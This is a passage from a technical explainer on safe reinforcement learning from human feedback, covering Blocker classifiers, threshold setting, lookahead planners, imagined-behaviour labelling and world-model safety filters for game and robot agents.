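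The TraCeS network, like the one Low and Kumar trained in 2024, summarises the history of a run, so in principle it can learn the three-second indicator rule. For each step, it estimates the factor by which that step multiplies the chance that the run is still acceptable. If the chance drops from 0.9 to 0.3 at step 31, the factor is one third. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so step 31 gets a high cost and an uneventful step gets almost none. An ordinary constrained learning algorithm then trains the policy on these costs, with the aim of making at least 90 percent of runs acceptable.

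Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, using a script to provide safety labels every 5 or 20 steps. The trained policies' average cost was below the hidden limit of 25 on every task. RLSF, which was given the limit, met it on seven of the eight tasks where both methods ran. Its cost was often far below the limit, as expected from its cautious bias, and TraCeS earned more reward on six of the eight.

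Sparser or less accurate labels weakened the results. With a single label at the end of each run, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks and was twice the limit on one of them. In a separate test with 1,000 labelled runs, making 5 percent of the labels wrong pushed the average cost over the limit on one of the four tasks.

Low and colleagues also ran a small study in which a human annotator labelled whether a simulated two-legged runner fell within 150 steps. They trained each method on 100 labelled runs and repeated the training three times. The runner stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs with TraCeS and in 15 with RLSF. A difference of five runs is too small to rank the methods, and with both the runner fell far too often for a task where a fall would be a catastrophe. Low and colleagues state that TraCeS aims for eventual compliance and that early exploration can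 be unsafe.

### Can yes-or-no labels make training itself safe?

Under strong assumptions, "safe" and "unsafe" labels can prevent harm even when the person gives them only after an episode ends. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) considers a cleaning robot whose owner answers questions only between episodes. Its algorithm, SABRE, lets the robot take an action only if the labels so far prove it safe. The robot can ask about actions it has not taken. For example, it may see a staircase, keep its distance, and find out later, before trying it, whether rolling forward from there would have been safe.

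SABRE requires a known family of candidate rules that contains the true one. Suppose the rule is that the robot must stay at least x centimetres from the stairs, where x is unknown. If 100 centimetres is labelled safe and 20 unsafe, the candidates that fit these labels differ on the distances in between. SABRE sends the robot to places where these candidates differ, using only policies that are safe under all of them, and then collects labels there.

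Numerical scores would make it much easier to learn where the danger begins. If the owner could give a score of 8 at 100 centimetres and 4 at 60, and the score fell in a straight line, the robot could work out that the score reaches zero at 20 centimetres without going any closer. It could not work out where the danger begins from two "safe" labels at the same distances.

The second requirement is a policy known to be safe in every state, such as standing still. Bennett and colleagues prove that if both requirements are met and the labels are exact, the agent never takes an unsafe action during training. Under further technical assumptions, the final policy is also close to the best safe one with high probability. The bound on labels grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, while the bound on episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε. Reducing ε from 1 percent to 0.01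 percent roughly doubles the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100.

In a small artificial task with five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and reached nearly the best possible reward. It needed labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it encountered. Other guarantees require far more human feedback. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the leading term in the bound on the number of human answers grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies it by 256.

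The first requirement is awkward when nobody can write the safety rule down, because the designer must still know a family of rules that contains it, such as all weighted sums of certain measurements. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation. A single wrong label can also eliminate the true rule from the candidates, and the guarantee is then lost. RLSF's majority vote would tolerate that mistake, but it offers no protection during training.

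Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, argue that the second requirement fails when a catastrophe is non-local, as when a car travelling at 100 km/h is one metre from a brick wall. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, instead assumes a known conservative policy that changes the state only a little at each step, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. It scores the safety of each state-action pair with a weighted sum of known features and assumes that a "safe" label becomes more likely as the score rises, so the labels can be noisy. It also requires similar situations to have similar features.

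Before each action, the algorithm calculates the lowest plausible score and subtracts the most that the score could fall before the episode ends. The agent must keep the result above a threshold z:

lowest plausible score now − largest possible fall by the end ≥ z

Under these assumptions, the agent stays safe to the end of the episode with high probability. But the possible fall grows with the number of steps remaining, even under the conservative policy, so a long episode must start far from danger.

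Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 random grid worlds, where a fifth of the moves did not go as intended. It took no unsafe actions and earned 76 percent of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An alternative that checked only the next action earned 86 percent but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. The safety rule in these worlds had exactly the form that LoBiSaRL relies on, in which the verdict depends on a weighted sum of known features. No such set of features is known for a street seen through a camera.

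## How is a program trained to block dangerous actions in the human's place?

Saunders and colleagues need no list of safety features, because they train the Blocker directly on pictures. In their experiments, its input was a frame from a video game together with the move that the agent wanted to make. Its output was a score between 0 and 1, which was higher the more the move resembled those that the overseer had blocked. The scheme has three phases:

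1. A person oversees a new agent from its first step, with the game slowed down. The overseer either allows each proposed action a or blocks it, sending a safe action a* to the game and a penalty r* to the agent. Either way, the computer stores the state s, the action a and the verdict.
2. The game pauses while the researchers train the Blocker on the stored verdicts and choose a threshold. From then on, the Blocker stops any action that scores above the threshold.
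3. The Blocker takes over from the overseer, the game returns to full speed, and the agent goes on learning. The Blocker stays in place for the rest of training.

Pong is a simple table-tennis game in which each player moves a paddle up and down. In this example, the catastrophe is the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the scheme's inventors, follows the paddle through two steps. The agent first proposes "down" while there is still room below, and the overseer allows it. When the agent proposes "down" again at the edge of the forbidden zone, the overseer sends "up" instead. The same action now has two different labels, so the Blocker has to learn from the picture and the action together.

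Labelling takes no extra effort, because letting an action through records it as safe. But if the overseer's attention lapses for a moment, a catastrophic action can be recorded as safe too. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues reviewed the recorded episodes and corrected the labels by hand. They also checked individual frames where the Blocker disagreed with the overseer.

### From a list of blocked actions to a classifier

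In a very small environment, a program can block dangerous actions without a classifier. Evans, in *Modular (“agent-agnostic”) Human-in-the-loop RL*, describes a grid world in which the program stores every pair of state and action that the human has blocked, and blocks it whenever it recurs. If the human makes no mistakes, they can leave once the agent has tried every action in every square. In a video game, the agent may never see exactly the same picture twice, so the program has to generalise from labelled pictures.

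Saunders and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, a standard type for images. It received colour pictures of 105 by 80 pixels, sharper than the grey ones the agents learned from. They left out pooling layers, which are common but discard some information about exact positions. The Pong network was tiny, with two convolutional layers of four filters each and two further layers of ten units.

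The overseer stays until the Blocker performs well on labels held back from its training. This test is reasonable, but passing it does not make the handover safe. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar Blocker trained in a small world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, the Blocker caught every dangerous action in the held-back data, but the agent still entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times without a Blocker.

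A test on early data cannot cover situations the agent reaches only later. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the scheme's lead author says a full handover may be impossible in many domains for this reason. The human would then have to keep watching, or a program would have to recognise new situations and call the human back.

The Blocker must stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid dangerous actions. Evans points out that some learning algorithms keep trying an action however often it has been penalized, for example because they occasionally pick an action at random. Agents may also forget old penalties.

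### Setting the threshold

Missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm. If the Blocker misses one, the harm happens immediately, and the aim of training without a single catastrophe has failed. A false alarm only makes the agent take a different action for one step.

Standard training does not reflect this difference, because it minimises cross-entropy, which penalises an error of a given size equally in either direction. Catastrophes are also rare in the data. In Pong they made up about one in 166 labelled observations, so a classifier that called everything safe would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues gave safe and catastrophic examples equal weight during training. In all their games, they relied on a low threshold to avoid missing catastrophes.

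They suggest setting the threshold very low at first, which causes many false alarms, and then raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task. The scores in this table are invented to show how that works in Pong.

| Proposed move (invented example) | Overseer's verdict | Score | Threshold 0.0001 | Threshold 0.02 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" from the middle | safe | 0.001 | false alarm | allowed | allowed |
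| "Down" from the middle | safe | 0.004 | false alarm | allowed | allowed |
| "Down", fairly low | safe | 0.06 | false alarm | false alarm | allowed |
| "Down" at the edge, ball in an unusual place | catastrophic | 0.31 | blocked | blocked | **miss** |
| "Down" at the edge | catastrophic | 0.98 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

At a threshold of 0.0001, the Blocker replaces every move with "up", so the paddle sticks to the top of the screen and the agent can't learn to play. At 0.02 the agent can use most of the screen, so the researchers choose this as the lowest workable threshold. A threshold of 0.2 would remove the last false alarm without missing either of the known catastrophes, but a catastrophe that nobody has labelled yet might score 0.1, which would be blocked at 0.02 but not at 0.2.

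The threshold must also stay below the lowest score of any known catastrophe, here 0.31. The agent may sometimes be unable to learn with a threshold that low. In that case no threshold will work, and the Blocker needs more labels or a better network.

### What a threshold can guarantee

Tuning by hand gives no guarantee about the next catastrophe. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) make this point about warning systems in general in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, and note that a system that always warns never misses anything but is useless. They get a guarantee from conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks.

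The idea is simple enough to apply to a Blocker. Suppose the researchers hold back N labelled catastrophes from training and set the threshold just below the lowest of their scores. If the next catastrophe comes from the same source as these, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 scores. The chance that it scores lowest, and so might slip under the threshold, is

1 / (N + 1)

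Saunders and colleagues had about 120 labelled catastrophes for Pong. Even if they had held back all of them, the lowest miss rate they could have guaranteed was 1 in 121, or about 0.8 percent. That would allow about eight misses on average in a thousand further attempts at a catastrophe. A guarantee of one miss in 10,000 would take 9,999 labelled catastrophes.

Holding back catastrophes is wasteful when there are so few. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, found a way to use the same examples for both purposes. A person watches a robot and stops it when its behaviour looks unsafe, which gives N unsafe states. The program then does the following:

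1. For each unsafe state, it measures the distance to the nearest other unsafe state.
2. It sorts these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted miss rate ε, it picks the distance in position k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and calls it r.
4. It gives a warning whenever the robot comes within r of any recorded unsafe state.

With 25 unsafe states and a permitted miss rate of 20 percent, k is 21. Feldman and colleagues tried these numbers on a simulated quadcopter, using a version of the method that also uses recorded safe states. The quadcopter crashed in 52 percent of its flights without the warning system and had no collisions in 50 test flights with it. The smallest miss rate they can guarantee is again 1/(N + 1).

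This method suits subjective safety rules because it needs only yes-or-no labels. But the guarantee depends on the robot's policy staying the same between labelling and use. An agent's policy changes throughout training, so later catastrophes may look quite different from the ones in the ranking.

### When false alarms do damage

A false alarm costs the agent little if another action is nearly as good, but blocking the best action over and over can prevent it from learning the task. Abel and colleagues work out when an overseer with rough knowledge can avoid this. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards. Suppose the overseer's estimate of it, Q_H, is never wrong by more than β. The overseer then blocks an action only if

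Q_H(s, a) < (highest Q_H in state s) − 2β

At worst, the overseer rates the best action β too low and some other action β too high. The best action then looks 2β worse than the other, which is not enough for the overseer to block it. By similar reasoning, any action the overseer allows is at most 4β worse than the best one.

Rough estimates are enough when catastrophes are much worse than anything else, as they usually are. In the grid world with a reward of +1 for the goal and −200 for lava, the overseer's estimates could be off by almost 50 and this rule would still block every step into the lava. Blocking is hard when a dangerous action looks almost as good as a safe one.

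Some false alarms come from the overseer, and the Blocker learns to repeat them. In a driving simulator example from Xue, An and Yan's *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, a program trained to imitate human interventions was likely to call for one at a moment when the car was safe, probably because people had been overcautious near danger zones. In the system the paper proposes, a program decides when to ask for help, and the person then judges whether the request was justified, which gives the person more time to think. But the person also has to take over the driving after each request, so the system doesn't suit people who can only judge.

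Overcaution can also be deliberate. Evans suggests that the overseer block actions well before they become dangerous. The margin allows for human error, and the wider class of blocked actions may be easier for the Blocker to learn. For instance, "low on the screen" may be simpler to recognise than the exact edge of the forbidden zone.

### What happens instead of the blocked action

The human chooses a replacement action each time they block something, so the Blocker could in principle learn to imitate that choice too. Saunders and colleagues say that it should. They left this step out of their experiments because it would have turned a yes-or-no classification into a harder learning problem, and they thought it unlikely to change their conclusions. They used a simpler rule for each game. In Pong this was the fixed "up", and the other two games had more flexible rules:

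- In Space Invaders, the replacement was the agent's own action with "fire" removed. If the agent wanted to move left and shoot, it just moved left.
- In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again. The Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest score, so that at least one was available.

The rules for Pong and Space Invaders work only because somebody knew in advance which actions would be safe. In a real task, that may be hard to know. Braking is often the right replacement for a car, but not if a lorry is close behind. Making the agent choose again requires no such knowledge, so it suits an overseer who can recognise danger but can't say what to do about it. However, this method depends entirely on the Blocker's scores. If the Blocker underrates the danger of an action, the agent may settle on that action after a few tries.

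There is some evidence that simple replacements are good enough. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three approaches in cases where a mathematical model can prove which actions are safe:

- **Replacement** swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or for the output of a failsafe controller. Always moving "up" in Pong is a very simple failsafe.
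- **Projection** picks the safe action closest to the one the agent wanted, much as removing "fire" does in Space Invaders.
- **Masking** lets the agent choose only from safe actions in the first place.

Replacement did best on average across five learning algorithms on tasks with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. But all three approaches could rely on actions that had been proved safe, and there is no such proof when a Blocker is trained on human verdicts.

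More recent robot systems do learn what to do instead. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose between leaving the robot's policy in control, steering the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and running a plan built from ready-made movements. It also learns when to hand control back. Across five real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the robot succeeded in about 90 percent of trials. The human intervention rate was 0.77 percent, compared with 54 percent for Luo, Xu and colleagues' 2024 system. But the method depends on demonstrations, and its main purpose is efficient learning. For safety, a human can still override the robot at any time.

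### Pong and Space Invaders

Two of the paper's authors, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, acted as overseers. Human oversight lasted about four and a half hours for each game, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind protective barriers.

| | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated catastrophe | the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | the agent shoots its own barriers |
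| Learning algorithm | A3C, which adjusts the policy directly | Double DQN, which estimates the value of each action |
| Labelled observations | about 20,000 | about 40,000 |
| Catastrophes without oversight | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 |
| Catastrophes with human, then Blocker | 0 | 0 |

The agents without oversight had little reason to avoid these outcomes. Ordinary Pong has no penalty for a low paddle. In Space Invaders, keeping the barriers intact helps the player, but the agents never became good enough to learn this.

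Space Invaders also showed that successful blocking can leave the Blocker short of examples. The agent normally starts on the left. After the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it was not penalised. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier, so the overseer had nothing to label there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting those labels would have taken 70 hours. Instead, they alternated between starting the agent on the left, in the centre and on the right, and returned to the normal start once human oversight ended.

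This solution worked because the researchers could see which labels were missing and could place the agent anywhere. In a real environment, starting a car or robot next to each kind of danger may be difficult or risky, and some dangers may be unknown.

A draft of the paper in Evans's slides examines what the Pong Blocker had learned. The human never let the paddle get within a distance of 20 of the forbidden zone, so the training data had no images of the paddle closer than that. The Blocker had to stop "down" just above 20, but not much beyond 23, where blocking it would have restricted the agent for no reason. When tested on distances below 20, the Blocker correctly blocked every "down", but it also blocked most "up" moves, even though moving up is the way out. The mistake did no harm in Pong, where blocked actions were replaced with "up", but it might have in a game with a different replacement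 rule.

Blocking also changes the game for the agent, because pressing "down" near the bottom now moves the paddle up. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that this made the game harder to learn. In both games their agents played well and improved faster than agents that received penalties without being blocked. The earlier draft, however, reports that in Pong the blocked agent learned about as fast as the penalised one but reached a slightly lower score, because the Blocker was overcautious. In Space Invaders, the agent's performance did not suffer, although blocking could have ruled out the useful tactic of shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it. The agent didn't seem to use this tactic anyway.

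A few hours of human judgement can be enough to train a reliable Blocker when the danger is easy to recognise. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the same scheme made them much rarer but did not eliminate them.

Neither Pong nor Space Invaders tests the scheme on a subjective safety rule. A programmer could write the Pong rule in one line, as a minimum height for the paddle. The overseers also chose the rules themselves, so they had no reason to disagree about what counted as a catastrophe. In the 2020 interview, Saunders suggested a chatbot whose offensive replies a person blocks before anyone reads them. This would be a better test, because people often disagree about what is offensive.

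## What can be done when blocking the last action comes too late?

Xu and colleagues tested their method on PuckWorld, a simulation in which an agent steers a sliding puck and must keep it away from an obstacle. In one version, PuckWorld-L, the puck's top speed is 0.025 units of distance per step, and the agent can change the speed by at most 0.002 per step. Stopping from top speed therefore takes 13 steps (0.025 / 0.002 = 12.5, rounded up). In another version, PuckWorld-H, the agent can stop the puck from top speed in one step.

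With speed v and maximum deceleration a, the puck needs about v²/2a = 0.16 units to stop. At top speed it covers that distance in just over six steps. If the overseer first intervenes when the puck is five steps from the obstacle, braking will not prevent the collision, though the puck may still be able to swerve. To block early enough, the overseer would have to judge the braking distance at every speed, so Xu and colleagues use a program to look ahead instead.

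### Simulating the next few steps

Their method, MBHI, combines several Blockers with a dynamics model. Before each real action, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the next H steps. The current policy chooses the actions, and the dynamics model predicts where they lead.
2. The Blockers score the danger of each simulated step.
3. The program takes the highest score, max(B₁, B₂, …, B_H), where B_k is the score for simulated step k.
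4. If the highest score is below a threshold, the agent takes its action. Otherwise the program blocks the action and a planner chooses a replacement.

The program uses the highest score rather than the average because danger is often brief. If nine simulated steps score 0.01 and one scores 0.9, the average is about 0.1, which could easily fall below a threshold. But each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If each simulated step had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a ten-step simulation would have a nearly 10 percent chance of at least one.

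The planner uses model predictive control, a standard engineering technique. It tries out sequences of actions in the dynamics model, picks the best one, carries out only the beginning of it, then plans again from the new state. The human therefore never has to show or name a safe action. For instance, if a lorry is close behind a car, the planner can compare braking with changing lanes in simulation. This works only if the dynamics model predicts the lorry's movement well and the Blockers classify the collision as dangerous.

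The planner should subtract the Blockers' danger score when it scores a sequence, but in one equation and a later passage, the paper adds it. Suppose a fast route toward an obstacle scores 5 before danger is counted and 9 for danger, while a slow route scores 3 before danger and 1 for danger. Subtracting the danger score gives −4 for the fast route and 2 for the slow one, so the planner takes the slow route. Adding it gives 14 and 4, so the planner would take the fast route. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's next equation has a minus sign, but anyone who reimplements the method from the first equation would get a planner that favors dangerous routes.

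MBHI also gives the agent an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying unfamiliar things, but switches it off where the Blockers predict danger. Otherwise, the bonus could work against the Blockers. The program keeps turning the agent away from the obstacle, so the area around it stays unfamiliar and the bonus would keep drawing the agent back.

### What the lookahead achieved

Xu and colleagues used a lookahead of ten steps in PuckWorld-L and one step in PuckWorld-H. Ten steps is enough even though the puck takes 13 to stop, because at top speed it travels 0.25 units in ten steps and needs only 0.16 to brake. The warning therefore comes almost four steps before the puck must start braking.

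In five simulated tasks, they compared MBHI with several other methods, including HIRL, the original scheme of Saunders and colleagues. They gave HIRL the same planner, so it had an equally good source of replacement actions. It still failed on every task except PuckWorld-H, where one step is enough to stop. This is good evidence that the lookahead itself matters, because a planner can't help once the puck is too close to stop in time.

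MBHI had fewer catastrophes than the methods it was compared with and learned from less experience. However, it did not eliminate catastrophes in any environment, and it came close only in PuckWorld. The results were also sensitive to the settings, which is a practical problem because trying different settings on a real machine could cause the accidents the method is supposed to prevent.

The published procedure also has a gap at the start of training. It begins with 100,000 random steps, and the paper mentions neither an overseer nor a safety check for them. A phase like this is hard to avoid because the dynamics model can't predict anything until it has data. But if nobody was watching, the agent could have hit the obstacle at any point during these steps, and the near-zero counts may leave out the most dangerous part of training. In a real car, a person would have to supervise these steps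 without help from the lookahead.

Like the Atari games, these tasks don't test a subjective safety rule, because the danger is a visible obstacle. The experiments show that labels on the obstacle alone can be enough to stop a puck in time, but not whether the same approach would work for a judgement such as "that was too aggressive".

### A planner can also help the Blocker learn

Prakash and colleagues had already combined a Blocker with a dynamics model in 2019. They used two small grid worlds: the one with water mentioned earlier, which represents an island, and another with fire. Their system trains in three stages:

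- For 50 episodes, the agent explores at random while the dynamics model learns to predict the next state and reward.
- For 150 episodes, a planner simulates random sequences of actions, takes the first action of the most rewarding one, and plans again.
- The planner's successful runs then give a model-free agent a starting policy, which it improves over another 1,000 episodes.

The Blocker takes over from the human after at most 1,000 steps. The table shows how many catastrophes occurred during training, with and without each part of the system.

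| Training method | Grid with fire | Island with water |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free agent with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Planner first, with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The full system reduced catastrophes by 96 percent in the first world and 88 percent in the second. On the island, the Blocker helped the model-free agent only a little, but with the planner it prevented most of the remaining catastrophes.

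One reason for this result is that the planner gets the agent to the goal with less trial and error. Prakash and colleagues also think the planner explores more varied situations, which gives the Blocker better training data. The Blocker checked only the next action, so looking further ahead cannot be the reason. Checking one action is enough in a grid world where the agent has no momentum.

Their own figures support this only in part. Across the four amounts of training data they tried, the Blocker caught an average of 98 percent of dangerous actions when trained with the planner's data and 98.5 percent without it, although they report that the planner's data raised the average. The planner's data did reduce false alarms, which may help an agent learn faster. After 750 steps of human oversight, 80 percent of the actions the Blocker blocked were dangerous when it was trained with the planner's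 data, compared with 52 percent without it.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

In MBHI, somebody still has to watch the agent for the first 100,000 steps, before the Blocker is ready. Another approach is to keep the agent out of the real environment until it has learned what is dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed such a method, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. It first learns a dynamics model from recorded behaviour, then uses the model to generate new behaviour and shows it to a person. The person labels each step "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training, using a planner that looks for steps with good predicted labels.

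The program could show the person random simulations, but most of these would teach it little. ReQueST instead looks for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree, because a label there is likely to change their predictions
- behaviour that the networks rate very highly, in case they are wrong and the agent would exploit the mistake
- behaviour that they rate as very bad, which provides examples of danger
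- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far

A simulation that is ideal for one of these purposes may be physically impossible or incomprehensible. ReQueST therefore looks for the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how well τ serves the purpose and p(τ) is how likely the model considers it. A large λ keeps the simulations realistic, while λ = 0 lets the program imagine almost anything.

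Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple map with a trap in one corner. The agent started in the opposite corner during training and near the trap at test time. Methods that learned only from real behaviour had no examples of the trap, and their agents failed in 75 percent of tests. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

The task was designed to suit ReQueST very well. With λ = 0, it could place the imagined agent anywhere on the map, including inside the trap. In a car-racing game with image input, realistic simulations worked best. In all these experiments, a program with access to the right answers supplied the labels. The dynamics model also came from random exploration, which may itself enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that one dynamics model can serve many later tasks, so the harm happens only once, but even one catastrophe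 is unacceptable.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random exploration with exploration by careful people. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is unsafe. In another, the distance between two blocks determines the agent's reward, and the agent must not touch either block.

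Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, 160 hours in total. They had to go everywhere they safely could, but didn't have to eat the apples. Contractors spent another ten hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve under each one that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near danger. After a first round of 500 clips, the program produced 200 more that it predicted would be especially good or bad, so that the contractors could correct its mistakes.

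In the arena without walls, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the arena's size. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. All of ReQueST's violations during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The finished ReQueST agent also made few mistakes, but it ate two apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

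Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained an unsafe event and repeated the process. The agent was about as safe as before. This encouraging result suggests that the agent can learn to stay away from the edge without anyone falling off it, because people can mark the area near the edge as bad.

Replacing the curves with the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" worked much less well, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Rahtz and colleagues explain that only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the program had very few examples of success. This problem comes from learning the task from labels, so it should matter less where the reward is already known and only the safety rule is missing.

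### Who explores first?

ReQueST requires less skill from people than demonstration does. Contractors have to walk around without falling off, but they don't have to be good at collecting apples. Somebody still has to operate the machine safely in enough different situations for the dynamics model to learn how it behaves. As Rahtz and colleagues point out, only a few experts could do this with a helicopter, and if it is to perform aerobatics, they would have to fly the manoeuvres themselves. People who can recognise danger but can't operate the machine safely can still judge the imagined clips, but someone else has to provide the recordings.

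Some dangers also give no warning that a camera could record. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, everything is fine until it lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording what happens when the robot drops plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker way to produce imagined behaviour. Its method, DROPJ, uses a world model, a dynamics model that predicts what the agent will see, so a person can play it like a video game. The person plays for a few minutes, deliberately driving both well and badly. ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each 50-step clip, so the user waited about four hours in total for its best model for a car-racing game, compared with five minutes spent playing in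 the world model.

The person then compares pairs of clips from the game. They first say whether each clip is safe, and choose the better one only if both are. If exactly one clip is safe, the program marks it as preferred and gives that preference full weight, while a preference between two safe clips counts for less. Training on 500 of these pairs produced a car that slowed for bends and almost never touched the grass. A car trained on preferences without the safety questions drove faster but left the road more often.

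During this training the car never drove in the real environment, which was another video game, so it never touched the real grass. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. However, this comparison leaves out the 600 episodes of human driving that Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded in the real environment to train their world model. The driving was mostly safe but included some deliberate mistakes, so that the model would learn what driving on grass looks like. For real machines they propose controlled mistakes, such as letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers.

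With 25 recordings instead of 600, the model could hardly draw a bend, but the car still drove fairly well. With 10, the car could no longer plan a route. Wrong answers about safety did more damage. When Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified up to 10 percent of the answers about pairs with at least one unsafe clip, the car still drove acceptably, but above 15 percent it no longer drove safely. The person also had to skip clips in which the model had generated nonsense. The world model was a simple, older type, and a newer one might produce fewer such clips.

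### Finding the point of no return

MBHI checks what will happen if the agent keeps following its current policy. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead checks whether anything the agent could do would still prevent the catastrophe, using a world model and a classifier trained on images that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

The world model first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, z. The classifier gives z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the situation is unsafe. The program then looks for a function V that satisfies an equation of this form (leaving out a discount factor):

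V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the situation that the world model predicts after action a. If V(z) is negative, either the situation is already unsafe or every available action leads to one from which failure is inevitable.

For example, a robot might drive along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by one square per step, and then it moves. If it is three squares from the wall with a speed of two, it can slow to one, move a square, and then stop, so V is positive. If the wall is the next square and the speed is two, it can slow only to one and will hit the wall, so V is negative even though the robot hasn't hit anything yet. The person only has to label the collision, and the program works out how early it becomes inevitable.

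The same calculation yields a policy that steers away from failure, so the program can also supply the replacement action. Engineers can put this safety filter around any agent. The agent chooses its own actions until V comes close to zero, and then the filter takes over. The filter can interfere less than MBHI because it doesn't need to block an agent that is heading toward failure but still has time to avoid it. But waiting until the last safe moment leaves little room for error if the world model is slightly wrong about the brakes.

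The classifier also needs images of failures, which somebody must record or stage. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the filter easier to adapt once the world model exists. During training, it treats images from the recordings as possible examples of what to avoid. A user can then specify a new danger by supplying a picture of it, without writing a rule or training a new filter. This suits people who know an unacceptable situation when they see one, though a single picture can't easily express a rule about speed or what happened earlier.

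### How far ahead can a learned model see?

All these methods depend on predictions, and small errors grow when each prediction is the starting point for the next. If a model adds an error of 1 percent at every step and the existing error grows by a tenth each time, the total error is about 16 percent after ten steps and about 57 percent after twenty. The lookahead therefore has to be long enough to cover the braking distance but short enough for the predictions to be useful. For a heavy, fast machine, there may be no lookahead that meets both conditions.

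A world model's errors are likely to be largest in dangerous situations, because a model trained mainly on safe recordings has seldom seen a near-collision. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that in unfamiliar situations a world model can predict a harmless future that won't happen, and the filter then lets the agent continue. This can happen even with dangers that people have labelled, because the classifier's only input is the world model's prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the model's errors while the robot is running. The filter then assumes the worst future consistent with errors of that size, so it becomes more cautious when the predictions have been poor. This made robots safer than existing filters did, both in simulation and on real hardware.

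World models have improved a lot since Xu and colleagues' paper. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, which trained a Minecraft-playing agent inside a video model learned largely from recordings. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar approach to safety, training robot policies entirely inside an interactive video model and scoring success and collisions separately.

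Even with better video, unfamiliar situations remain a problem, because training changes the policy and the changed policy gets into situations the earlier one didn't. The survey notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in those situations. To address this, World-VLA-Loop, another system the survey covers, adds runs of the updated policy to the model's training data. If those runs take place in the real world with a dangerous machine, somebody has to supervise them, which brings back the original difficulty.

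Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a real robot hand with 16 joints. Their system, WHIRL, uses a model that predicts only one step ahead, because errors built up too quickly when it predicted many steps. The operator presses a pedal to take over when the hand is about to drop something or leave its permitted area, and the model learns to predict whether the pedal will be down at the next step. Training then steers the policy away from situations where a takeover is likely.

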